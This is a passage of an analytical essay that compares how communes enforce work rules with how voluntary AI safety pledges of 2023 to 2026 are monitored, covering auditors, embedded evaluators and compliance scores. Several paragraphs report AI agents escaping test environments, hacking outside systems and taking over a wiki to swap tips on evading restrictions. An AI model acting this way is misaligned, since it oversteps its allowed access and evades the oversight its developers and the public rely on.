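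The system still has gaps. In C.A.L.L.'s *Twin Oaks' Labor Credit System* (2007), a member called Pele complains that people can easily abuse a system based on trust and honour, and finds this disheartening. Another member, Shal, points out that an hour of work earns one credit no matter how little gets done. He likes this because he is slow and the commune doesn't punish him for it. But it also means a member can meet the quota while working at half speed. Housemates can see who turned up, but find it harder to tell a slow worker from a lazy one.

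Communal living makes monitoring easy only when members stay long enough to recognise each other and are prepared to object. Everyone at Morning Star could see Read's dirty plates, but seeing them was not enough. At Drop City, according to Rabbit, "nobody knew anybody else", so even a visitor everybody saw taking the food had no reputation there to lose.

AI companies can't watch each other's daily work the way commune members can. A rival can use a company's new model as soon as it comes out, and can notice if no safety report comes with it, but it can't see which tests the company skipped or whether tired staff rushed through them in the last week before the launch. A company's report is like a Twin Oaks labour sheet that no other member could contradict. The company's own employees, like housemates, see enough to contradict it, but they depend on the company for their salaries. Another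 possibility is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company. The evaluator would see the daily work and, if somebody else paid them, wouldn't depend on the company for their whole income.

### From gossip to expulsion

Most penalties in a commune are too small for anyone to record. Someone makes a remark over breakfast, or people stop asking a member to join their shift. These penalties hurt more than they would in an ordinary workplace because the member can't go home afterwards. Shal told a newspaper, in an article that C.A.L.L. (2007) reprinted, that he could ignore a politician he disliked but had to live with the people who made decisions at Twin Oaks. He was complaining about decisions, but the same closeness makes a housemate's disapproval hard to escape.

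Some communes had a formal procedure for expressing disapproval. The best-known example is the mutual criticism of the Oneida Community, a Christian commune in nineteenth-century New York State. A member sat in silence while a committee, or sometimes the whole community, went through their faults. Kanter found that many of the successful communes she studied had used confession or criticism of this kind. These practices gave the group a response to bad behaviour that was stronger than gossip and much milder than expulsion. They also let members air complaints in front of the person concerned.

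East Wind has a modern version for newcomers. Under its *10.0 –18.0 Membership* policy, when a vote on a provisional member leads to a meeting, the organisers read out the comments from the ballot papers word for word, without the voters' names. The comments should be constructive and leave out personal grievances. If a majority of the votes are against the newcomer, their membership ends at once and they have a week to leave.

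Twin Oaks also tests people before accepting them. Visitors stay for three weeks, and under Twin Oaks' *Articles of Incorporation* successful applicants spend six months as provisional members before they can become full ones. If a newcomer leaves the dishes to others, members will therefore probably notice while it is still easy to turn the newcomer away. Twin Oaks can still expel people after that, though there seems to be no count of how often it has.

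The harshest description of the process comes from Clutterbuck, a former resident who fell out with the commune. In *Understanding Utopia*, he calls its "community feedback" sessions a verbal pillorying of an isolated offender. He says that members who question authority too much face these sessions or are forced out, either officially or by informal ostracism. His account is not neutral, but the friendly accounts come mostly from people who chose to stay. Even if he exaggerates, a group that can shame members for not working can also shame them for complaining, and outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening.

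Expulsion can also involve the state. Twin Oaks is a corporation that owns its land, so if someone it had expelled refused to leave, it could presumably ask the police to remove them as a trespasser. Gottlieb used the same power as an owner, reluctantly, when he made citizen's arrests under pressure from a court. The state has always protected Twin Oaks' right to decide who lives there, even though it never told members to wash up. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it looks, even if "enforcement" means only enforcement by the state.

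Companies could imitate the milder penalties fairly easily. Researchers already talk about which laboratories cut corners, and rival companies could practise mutual criticism by publishing detailed critiques of each other's safety tests. Signatories to a pledge could agree in advance to respond to a first breach with a private warning and to a second with a public statement. Expulsion is much harder to copy. A person who has to leave Twin Oaks loses their home, work and daily company at once. A company expelled from a pledge keeps its models, staff and customers, and no longer has to follow the rule. Expulsion would be a serious penalty only if somebody withheld something the company needs, such as chips, cloud computing, insurance or contracts. Rivals who agreed to do that might breach competition law.

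### Ostrom and Hechter on enforcement

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied similar problems in groups that shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Local people had managed these for generations, some for centuries, without dividing them up or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who collected the fines could keep half. In some Japanese villages, patrols guarded the common land and could demand cash and saké from rule-breakers.

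Ostrom drew eight design principles from the lasting cases and checked them against cases that had failed or were in trouble. Three of them describe the differences between the communes above quite closely. Lasting groups had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource. They also had monitors who were users themselves or answerable to the users, and graduated sanctions, which started small and grew heavier for repeated or serious breaches. Drop City had none of these, while Twin Oaks has all three in its provisional membership, labour sheets, and penalties that range from a reduced vacation to possible expulsion.

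Another of her principles is that lasting groups usually had at least minimal recognition from the government of their right to make their own rules. Sonoma County never gave Gottlieb that recognition, so Morning Star failed to meet this principle as well as the others, and we can't tell from its history which failure mattered most. Drop City collapsed without being bulldozed, which is a stronger reason to think that the lack of internal rules would have been enough to end Morning Star.

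Members of the groups Ostrom studied had more reason to watch each other than AI companies do. A herder who lets a neighbour overgraze will have thinner cows, so he has a reason to watch the neighbour even if nobody pays him. Safety tests mostly protect outsiders, so a company has less reason to check whether its rivals run them. A shared fear of public backlash is probably the best reason for companies to monitor each other, but that threat is much less immediate than a herder's loss of grass.

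In *Principles of Group Solidarity* (1987), the sociologist Michael Hechter argued that compliance depends on how much members need the group and how well the group can control them. Members need the group more when it gives them something valuable that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Control requires both monitoring and sanctions. In his theory, a group that has only dependence or only control can't expect its members to follow demanding rules.

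In the farm example, a member gains $30 by idling. If the others will notice with probability *p* and then impose a penalty worth *S*, the threat deters a purely selfish member only when *p* × *S* is more than $30. A penalty of $34 is enough if the others notice nine times in ten, but it has to exceed $300 if they notice one time in ten. Members' dependence on the group limits how large *S* can be, because a member who faces a penalty greater than membership is worth will leave.

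Hechter's theory fits what happened at Morning Star. The Jacopettis could easily live elsewhere, and they left when life at the ranch became unpleasant. Many of the runaways had fewer alternatives and may have depended heavily on the ranch, but it had no means of controlling them. Twin Oaks has both dependent members and a means of controlling them, since they rely on the commune for almost everything and see each other all day. Hechter also re-examined the nineteenth-century communes in Kanter's study and argued that many practices she thought built commitment had made members easier to monitor and sanction.

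By the same reasoning, a joint AI pledge is hard to enforce. The signatories are rivals who need very little from each other, so they can impose only small penalties. They also can't see much of each other's work, so they are unlikely to notice a breach. Hechter's theory predicts that such a group will either adopt undemanding rules or fail to keep demanding ones. Companies do depend heavily on their staff, investors and chip suppliers, and a pledge that those groups were willing to enforce would be more likely to hold.

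### Whether belief did the work

Some readers will think this account gives penalties too much credit. People joined Twin Oaks because they believed in sharing and equality. Members mostly fill in their labour sheets honestly, and the commune seldom seems to need its harsher measures. On this view, the quota is just a way for willing people to organise their work, and communes failed because they filled up with people who didn't share the founders' beliefs.

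A small group of friends who want the same things can apparently manage without penalties for a while. Morning Star's first residents got the work done without rules, and Richert says that Drop City was mainly artists, filmmakers and writers for its first three years. Selection also matters at Twin Oaks. Dakota recalls that many hippies were disappointed when they arrived because they found the place too structured and too focused on hard work. About 15 people a year were leaving in 2007, so those who stayed presumably minded the system least.

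Dishwashing at Twin Oaks is the best evidence that belief alone doesn't explain why commune members followed rules. The early members had pooled their savings to build an egalitarian society, but none of them would volunteer to wash up, so they had to make it compulsory. Belief seems to have been enough to get people to do work they found interesting or at least tolerable, but not a dull job that anyone could leave to somebody else. A good deal of AI safety testing may be that kind of job.

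A penalty can be effective even if it is rarely used. If everyone expects the others to notice when they shirk, few people will shirk and the group will rarely have to punish anyone. But an unnecessary penalty would also be rarely used, so a low number of expulsions doesn't show whether the penalty had an effect. The comparison with communes that had no penalties is more informative, but those communes also let in anyone who came, so it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the penalties.

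The members' own explanation suggests that belief and penalties work together. According to the 2001 account, visitors find the labour system uptight and ask why people can't all just chip in, but the structure lets members relax because they can trust that everyone is doing their share. Ostrom called this quasi-voluntary compliance, a term from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Most people in her cases were willing to follow the rules so long as they believed that others were too, and monitoring gave them grounds for that belief. The penalties were aimed at a few cheats, but they also reassured everyone else that they weren't fools to comply.

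The same could be true of AI companies. Suppose the leaders of every company sincerely want to delay a dangerous model for three months of testing, but each suspects that the others will use the delay to get ahead. Reliable monitoring might be enough to make them all wait, even with fairly weak penalties, because each could see that the others were waiting too. If one leader doesn't care about the danger, monitoring will only confirm the others' suspicions, and they will need a way to make skipping the tests a net loss for that leader's company.

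## What AI companies have pledged and how far they have complied

AI companies have signed four main collective safety pledges since 2023, all of them public and none with a stated penalty for breaking it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies keep these pledges, because most of the relevant work is visible only to employees. The most detailed scoring of compliance covers only the oldest pledge and uses evidence from before 2025.

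### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies signed at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated sound and pictures so people could recognise them, and publish what their models can and can't do. They also promised to research the risks to society and work on problems such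 as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House set up no way to monitor compliance with the commitments. It also did not specify how much red-teaming would be enough, or what a company must do to "protect children". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone. That the pledge outlasted the order may only mean that it did not require companies to do anything they wanted to avoid.

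### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. Most of the other seven were from outside the United States, including Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework. In it, the company would say which risks it considered intolerable, and it would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. On paper this is the most demanding promise in any of the four pledges, because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company writes its own framework and decides for itself where the limit lies, rather as if every member of Twin Oaks could set their own work quota. The public can read the frameworks and complain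 about them, but there is no penalty for ignoring one. ("Leaving the group" deals with promises of this kind that companies later withdrew.)

### The Accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one.

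Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
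2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model escapes from a test onto the internet and logs in to a stranger's server. The internal controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find out why and have them fixed. If the team doesn't, the auditor should notice, and both should tell the board committee. The example is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

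The company employs the people in the first two layers and hires the auditor for the third, and its directors make up the fourth. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or hold back a model that fails.

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards they would audit.

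The task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing to an inspector. Its chair, the Director of National Intelligence, runs a working group on the Accord with the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that another of its leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. In October the leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. That meeting also started a 120-day period in which the task force has to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends in mid-February 2027, so the companies' first deadlines will pass before anyone knows what the government plans to do about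 a company that misses them.

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines "binding" but adds that the consequences of missing one, if any, are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems the better description.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means people can blame a company for breaking it but can't enforce it in court. The Accord therefore relies on disapproval, like a remark over breakfast in a commune. Disapproval works only when it comes from someone the company needs.

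The companies have some reason to keep to the Accord. Senior executives signed it themselves, so none of them can later say that their company never agreed to it. The government also buys AI systems, so an angry president could make a breach expensive. But Trump has opposed new safety rules and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which doesn't suggest he will look for breaches. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord. It also notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would catch wrongdoers, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

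The signatories mostly defend the Accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it wasn't the only thing they would ever do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

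Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. This is probably true of some safety work, but companies would do that work without a pledge, just as a commune member who enjoys digging would dig without a rota. A pledge is needed for tests that cost a company more than the resulting trust is worth to it, and Huang's argument gives no reason to expect companies to run those.

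Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do little to address this objection, since the standards due in January are the companies' internal ones. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further. He told NPR that the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. His objection would apply to any voluntary pledge, and the Accord is too new to show whether he is right.

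On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had employees who could see the problem but no one who could make the executives listen. The Accord's board committee could do that, but only if its members are prepared to overrule the executives.

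### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is also the vaguest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles emerged from further confidential discussions that the foundation ran. The foundation published all ten principles on 4 December. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

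King Charles and large technology companies agreed that AI should serve people and the environment, that humans should stay in control of it, and that models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles also call for sharing the benefits fairly, but are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). No one appears to be responsible for checking whether companies follow them.

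Compliance with the principles would be difficult to check. A commune can tell whether a member washed the dishes on Tuesday, but it would struggle to enforce a rule that members should be considerate. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that the principles carry no penalties, and suggests that their value is as a public statement that people could later quote back at the companies. This might embarrass a company that had plainly put an AI system beyond human control, but it would do little about one that tested its models for two weeks instead of six.

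### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the companies had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledge, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They then searched the 16 companies' own publications for evidence that each company met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

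| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent, according to the results section of the published paper. (Its abstract has 54 per cent and the journal's web page has 52, but nothing important depends on the difference.)

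The companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the individual companies' scores.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or pictures got full marks. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent.

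Companies seem to have been better at keeping promises that also helped their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is a form of advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Rewards for finding flaws are an exception. Companies that offer them have good reason to publicise them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Salesforce offered rewards but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

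A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document from the company showing that it had kept its promise, not that it had broken it. They had no way to inspect the companies, and they left out leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score through what it chose to publish. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves, and still score zero. Some of the signatories also built few models of their own, so they had few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues accept that companies can have good reasons for secrecy, but argue that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

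The scores can also be too generous, because the scorers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53 per cent. The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without a pledge.

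The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. This gap would support the comparison with communes if belonging to a group of peers made the six comply, but they included the leading developers, which had the most safety work to report. They also earned one of the 30 points largely by being members, although one point can't account for a gap that size.

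The journalist Melissa Heikkilä came to broadly similar conclusions in an earlier check for *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting. Her evidence also came from the companies, so both studies may have missed the same things.

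The scores by Wang and colleagues are based on information available by 31 December 2024, so they are now almost two years old. They don't cover the Seoul commitments, and they predate both the Accord and the incidents that led to it. A single scoring also can't show whether compliance was improving or declining, which we would need to know to compare it with the survival of commune rules.

### Evaluators inside the company

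Evaluators working inside a company could check many of the things that Wang and colleagues couldn't. In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Their job is to verify safety practices and report incidents, and they may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei, who was also calling for the industry to slow down, wanted every frontier AI company to give evaluators this access, but Anthropic committed to it without waiting for the others.

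This goes further than the Accord, under which a visit and a private report from an auditor would presumably be enough. The right to publish is as important as the access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Researchers later found that the company had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which rogue agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions. An evaluator with an employee's access and the right to publish would have had a good chance of hearing about the wiki and could have told the public.

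### An AI company and a shared kitchen

An AI company is much harder to monitor than a commune, even with evaluators on site. Everyone at Twin Oaks notices when dinner hasn't been made, but a model can work well and satisfy customers even if the company skipped a safety test. The omission may not matter for two years, or ever. Evaluators therefore have to know which tests should have been run and check whether they were.

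Commune members also watch each other, while an evaluator at Anthropic watches only Anthropic. Its rivals can read what the evaluator publishes, but Anthropic learns nothing about them unless they let evaluators in too. AI companies would get the reassurance that Twin Oaks members get from their labour system only if evaluators worked inside every serious competitor.

The evaluator's position is also less secure than that of commune members who watch one another. Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave, but a Twin Oaks member can't exclude the other 84 adults from the commune's shared spaces.

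Housemates can also act on what they see, by complaining over dinner or voting against a newcomer, while an evaluator can only publish its findings. Publishing could still change a company's incentives a great deal because, as on the ten-person farm, a much smaller penalty is enough when a breach is likely to come to light. Customers and investors would never ruin a company for skipping a test, but they might well impose a modest loss. However, none of the four pledges commits anyone to doing so.

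## Requirements that are costly to accept

A costly requirement is one burdensome enough to deter people from joining a commune if they don't intend to stay or contribute. A commune can require every newcomer to give up their savings or their sex life, for example. The nineteenth-century communes that demanded the most seem to have lasted longest. Researchers disagree about why, and the pattern may hold only for religious communes, which would make it a poor guide to AI companies.

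### Kanter's six processes

In Kanter's theory, every commune has three problems: keeping its members, getting them to care about each other, and getting them to obey the rules. Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, called the solutions continuance, cohesion and control, and proposed two processes that support each. Twaddle (1982), in *Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion*, explains that one process in each pair detaches members from their old lives and the other attaches them to the group.

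| Kind of commitment | Process | What it asks of members | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuance | Sacrifice | Give up something they enjoy | No alcohol, tobacco, meat or sex |
| Continuance | Investment | Put in something they can't get back | Signing over all property on joining |
| Cohesion | Renunciation | Cut ties with outsiders | Leaving the commune less than once a year |
| Cohesion | Communion | Share daily life | Taking turns at pleasant and unpleasant jobs |
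| Control | Mortification | Give up their old idea of themselves | Mutual criticism at Oneida |
| Control | Transcendence | Submit to something greater than themselves | Trust in a leader who speaks for God |

(In the 1968 article, Kanter called the last process "surrender".)

Some communes used several of these processes at once. *The Success of American Communes*, by Thies, describes Ephrata, a religious commune that began in Pennsylvania in 1732. Its celibate brothers and sisters wore rough wool, went barefoot whenever they could, and pulled their own carts instead of using animals. Its corridors were only 20 inches wide, to remind them that the way to eternal life is narrow. The Harmony Society, a German sect that came to America in 1805, was gentler. Its leader, George Rapp, asked everyone to share their property and even married couples to give up sex, but members could keep household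 gardens. Thies thinks trust in Rapp held them together more than surveillance or hardship did.

Kanter explained the effect of sacrifice by people's wish to be consistent. Someone who has given up a lot for something tends to value it more, because otherwise the sacrifice would seem foolish. Twaddle connects this with a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which some people had to go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. The discussion was dull, but those people found the group more attractive than did people who had got in easily. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but not that it is strong enough to keep people doing farm work in a commune for twenty years.

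To test her theory, Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century communes, using the 25-year threshold to separate successful from unsuccessful ones. Twaddle gives some of the results. Of the lasting communes, 57 per cent had a special word for outsiders, while none of the short-lived ones did. In 63 per cent of the lasting communes, members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group, compared with 23 per cent of the others. All the lasting communes held regular group meetings and had strict rules about coming and going.

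These differences are large, but they come from very few communes. A figure of 63 per cent could mean five communes out of eight, and one more or one fewer would move it by 12 or 13 points. More seriously, as Bader and colleagues point out, every commune in Kanter's sample that lasted 25 years was religious. Kanter played down the importance of religion, but her comparison can't show whether these communes lasted because of their practices or because of the beliefs behind them. The sociologist John Hall reanalysed her data and found that commitment was strongest where members shared an ethnic background or a belief in otherworldly powers.

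Kanter's coding also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Rubin and colleagues report Jonathan Andelson's objection that she coded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point. A commune that survived for sixty years had far more time to try celibacy than one that collapsed after eight months, so older communes would have appeared to use more practices even if none of them affected survival. Long-lived communes probably also left fuller records. Andelson also objected that counting practices doesn't measure how strong each one is, and giving up coffee is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up sex.

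### How a burden can keep out free riders

In Kanter's account, making a sacrifice changes the people who make it. The theory of costly signalling, which anthropologists borrowed from economics and biology, explains the same practices by their effect on who joins. Anyone can claim to believe in the commune, so accepting a demand that only a sincere person would accept is stronger evidence of belief.

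Such a demand screens out free riders if committed members gain more from joining than they lose by meeting it, and free riders gain less than they lose. The ten-person farm shows why these conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose nine people already work there and a tenth applies. An applicant who plans to work would gain $60 a day, and one who plans not to would gain $90. Because the free rider gains more, a burden that falls equally on everyone will drive away the worker first.

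| Daily requirement | Worker's net gain | Idler's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $90 | Both |
| A rule that costs everyone $70 | –$10 | $20 | Only the idler |
| Two hours of prayer, which cost the worker $10 and the idler $100 | $50 | –$10 | Only the worker |

The $70 rule is worse than no rule because it leaves only idlers on the farm. Requiring prayer works in this example because the people who are willing to work are believers who don't much mind praying, while idlers find it unbearable. The requirement would not keep out a lazy believer.

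A nonrefundable joining fee, by contrast, keeps out people who plan to leave soon, whether or not they plan to work. Suppose the worker plans to stay for 1,000 days and would gain $60,000, while a Winter Shaker plans to stay for 100 days and would gain $9,000. A $20,000 fee would deter the Winter Shaker but not the worker. It also wouldn't deter an idler who planned to stay for 1,000 days, since that person would gain $90,000.

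In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* (2003), Sosis uses a graphical model to work out how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders out of a religious group. He also tries to explain why groups ask members to perform some rituals in private. A prayer that nobody sees can't signal anything to other members, so its value to the group presumably comes from its effect on the person praying. That is closer to Kanter's explanation, which is compatible with the signaling one, since a commune might attract sincere people by being strict and then make them more sincere.

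### Strict religious communes and strict secular ones

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the signalling theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They recorded the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members, such as abstaining from alcohol, wearing uniform clothing, giving up possessions or limiting contact with outsiders. Their best-known result is that religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, while extra demands made no clear difference among secular communes. They concluded that the results supported only some aspects of the theory.

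The screening conditions suggest one reason for the difference. Bader and colleagues summarise an argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that members of religious communes expect their main reward after death, while members of secular communes expect to be better off in this life. A Harmonist who gave up sex thought he was preparing for the return of Jesus, so he got something in exchange that an impostor didn't. But a socialist who gave up coffee would miss it about as much as a freeloader would. Secular communes may therefore have been imposing rules like the farm's $70 rule when they needed rules like the prayer, which are easier for sincere members to accept than for freeloaders.

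The lack of an effect in secular communes may also have simpler explanations. Many of them may have run out of money before their demands on members could make a difference. If they also demanded less than religious communes did, there would have been few strict secular communes to study, and researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. The missing effect is therefore a reason to doubt that costly requirements work outside religion, but it doesn't prove that they fail there.

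The effect in religious communes also needs explaining, because screening might not be the cause. Communes that were going to last anyway may have added rules as they aged. If that were the whole explanation, we might expect the same pattern among secular communes, but few of those lasted long enough to build up many rules. A trusted leader may also have produced both the strictness and the longevity. People who trusted Rapp would accept celibacy from him, and they might have stayed with him for decades even without that rule.

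Henrich's *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* proposes that costly acts mainly influence the people who watch them. Learning from others is risky because a person can recommend a belief they don't hold. Henrich argues that people protect themselves by looking for actions that would be costly to the speaker if the speaker didn't believe what they were saying. He notes that children tend not to believe in mermaids, which adults talk about but never act on. On this account, a barefoot brother at Ephrata showed his own faith and also made it easier for the next brother to believe. Henrich's mathematical model shows that a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other in this way, although a group that starts with too few people practising may end up with neither.

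His theory could help explain how strict communes kept the loyalty of children who grew up in them and had never chosen to join. Screening applicants can't explain that. But the model shows only that such a process is possible, not that it kept these communes alive.

A requirement can also harm the group that imposes it. The Harmony Society and Ephrata's order both required celibacy, which prevented them from raising children to replace their members. The Harmony Society had 1,000 members in 1817 and then shrank as they grew old and died. Ephrata's order aged in the same way, and it never recovered from a typhoid epidemic during the Revolutionary War, when the army was using the commune as a hospital. Both groups still count as successes by Kanter's standard.

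### Hippie communes and later ones

Hugh Gardner's *The Children of Prosperity* (1978), a study of thirteen hippie communes, is the closest thing to a direct test of Kanter's theory on such groups. According to Thies, Gardner built an index of commitment from the time and money members contributed, their communion with one another, their renunciation of the outside world and their abstinence, and he found that the more successful communes required more commitment. Bader and colleagues, however, cite the same book for the finding that sharing property or income shortened a group's life.

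Both can be true if the other parts of the index helped more than sharing hurt. Kanter's theory would then have held for these communes in general, but not for the practice that most people associate with them. Thirteen communes are too few to settle this, but Thies found something similar in data on 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937. Communes that scored higher on an index of commitment were more successful, and so were communes that allowed some private property.

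Kanter thought selection mattered in the hippie era. According to Talking About Organizations, she found that the communes of the 1960s and 1970s that aimed to serve society were more selective about members than those that aimed to escape it, and kept them committed for much longer.

Bader and colleagues' data on modern communes include two costly requirements, joining fees and income sharing. Between 1995 and 2000, 88 per cent of the communes with a joining fee survived, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. Survival rates were almost the same for communes that required income sharing (83 per cent) and those that did not (84 per cent). After adjustment for the communes' other characteristics, a joining fee was associated with about twice the odds of survival, and income sharing with less than half the odds, but the sample was too small to rule out chance in either case.

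The two results could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence, but they point in the directions that the farm example predicts. A joining fee deters people who plan to leave soon. Income sharing is also a burden, but it causes the free-rider problem. Harmonists with household gardens, by contrast, kept everything they grew in them. Communes seem to have gained most from requirements that were hard on free riders without making work less rewarding for everyone else.

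### What an insincere AI company would refuse to do

The same test applies to AI companies. An act is evidence that a company means to keep its safety pledge if the act is worthwhile for a sincere company but not for an insincere one. Signing a pledge fails this test because it costs nothing. Donating to safety research also fails. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $200 million to any company, in contracts and goodwill. Sincere and insincere companies would both give $100 million to get it, and neither would give $300 million. If anything, the insincere company could afford to give more, since it saves money by skipping safety tests.

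A deposit would work better. Each company could put up $1 billion and lose it if an independent auditor found that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run. A company that means to run the tests might face a 5 per cent chance of losing the deposit by mistake, an expected cost of $50 million. If the reputation is worth $200 million, that company would come out $150 million ahead. A company that means to skip the tests and has a 60 per cent chance of getting caught would expect to lose $600 million, three times what the reputation is worth. No frontier AI company appears to have made such an offer.

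A company could also release its staff from any agreement that stops them from reporting safety problems, or admit embedded evaluators who may publish what they find. These measures might embarrass an honest company, but they would hurt a dishonest one much more. Like the deposit, they depend on somebody being able to detect a breach. Ephrata's harsh requirements could screen applicants before anyone had watched them work, because a person who hated hardship and prayer would be unhappy from the first morning. It's hard to think of anything a careless AI company would dislike in the same way, other than the risk of getting caught.

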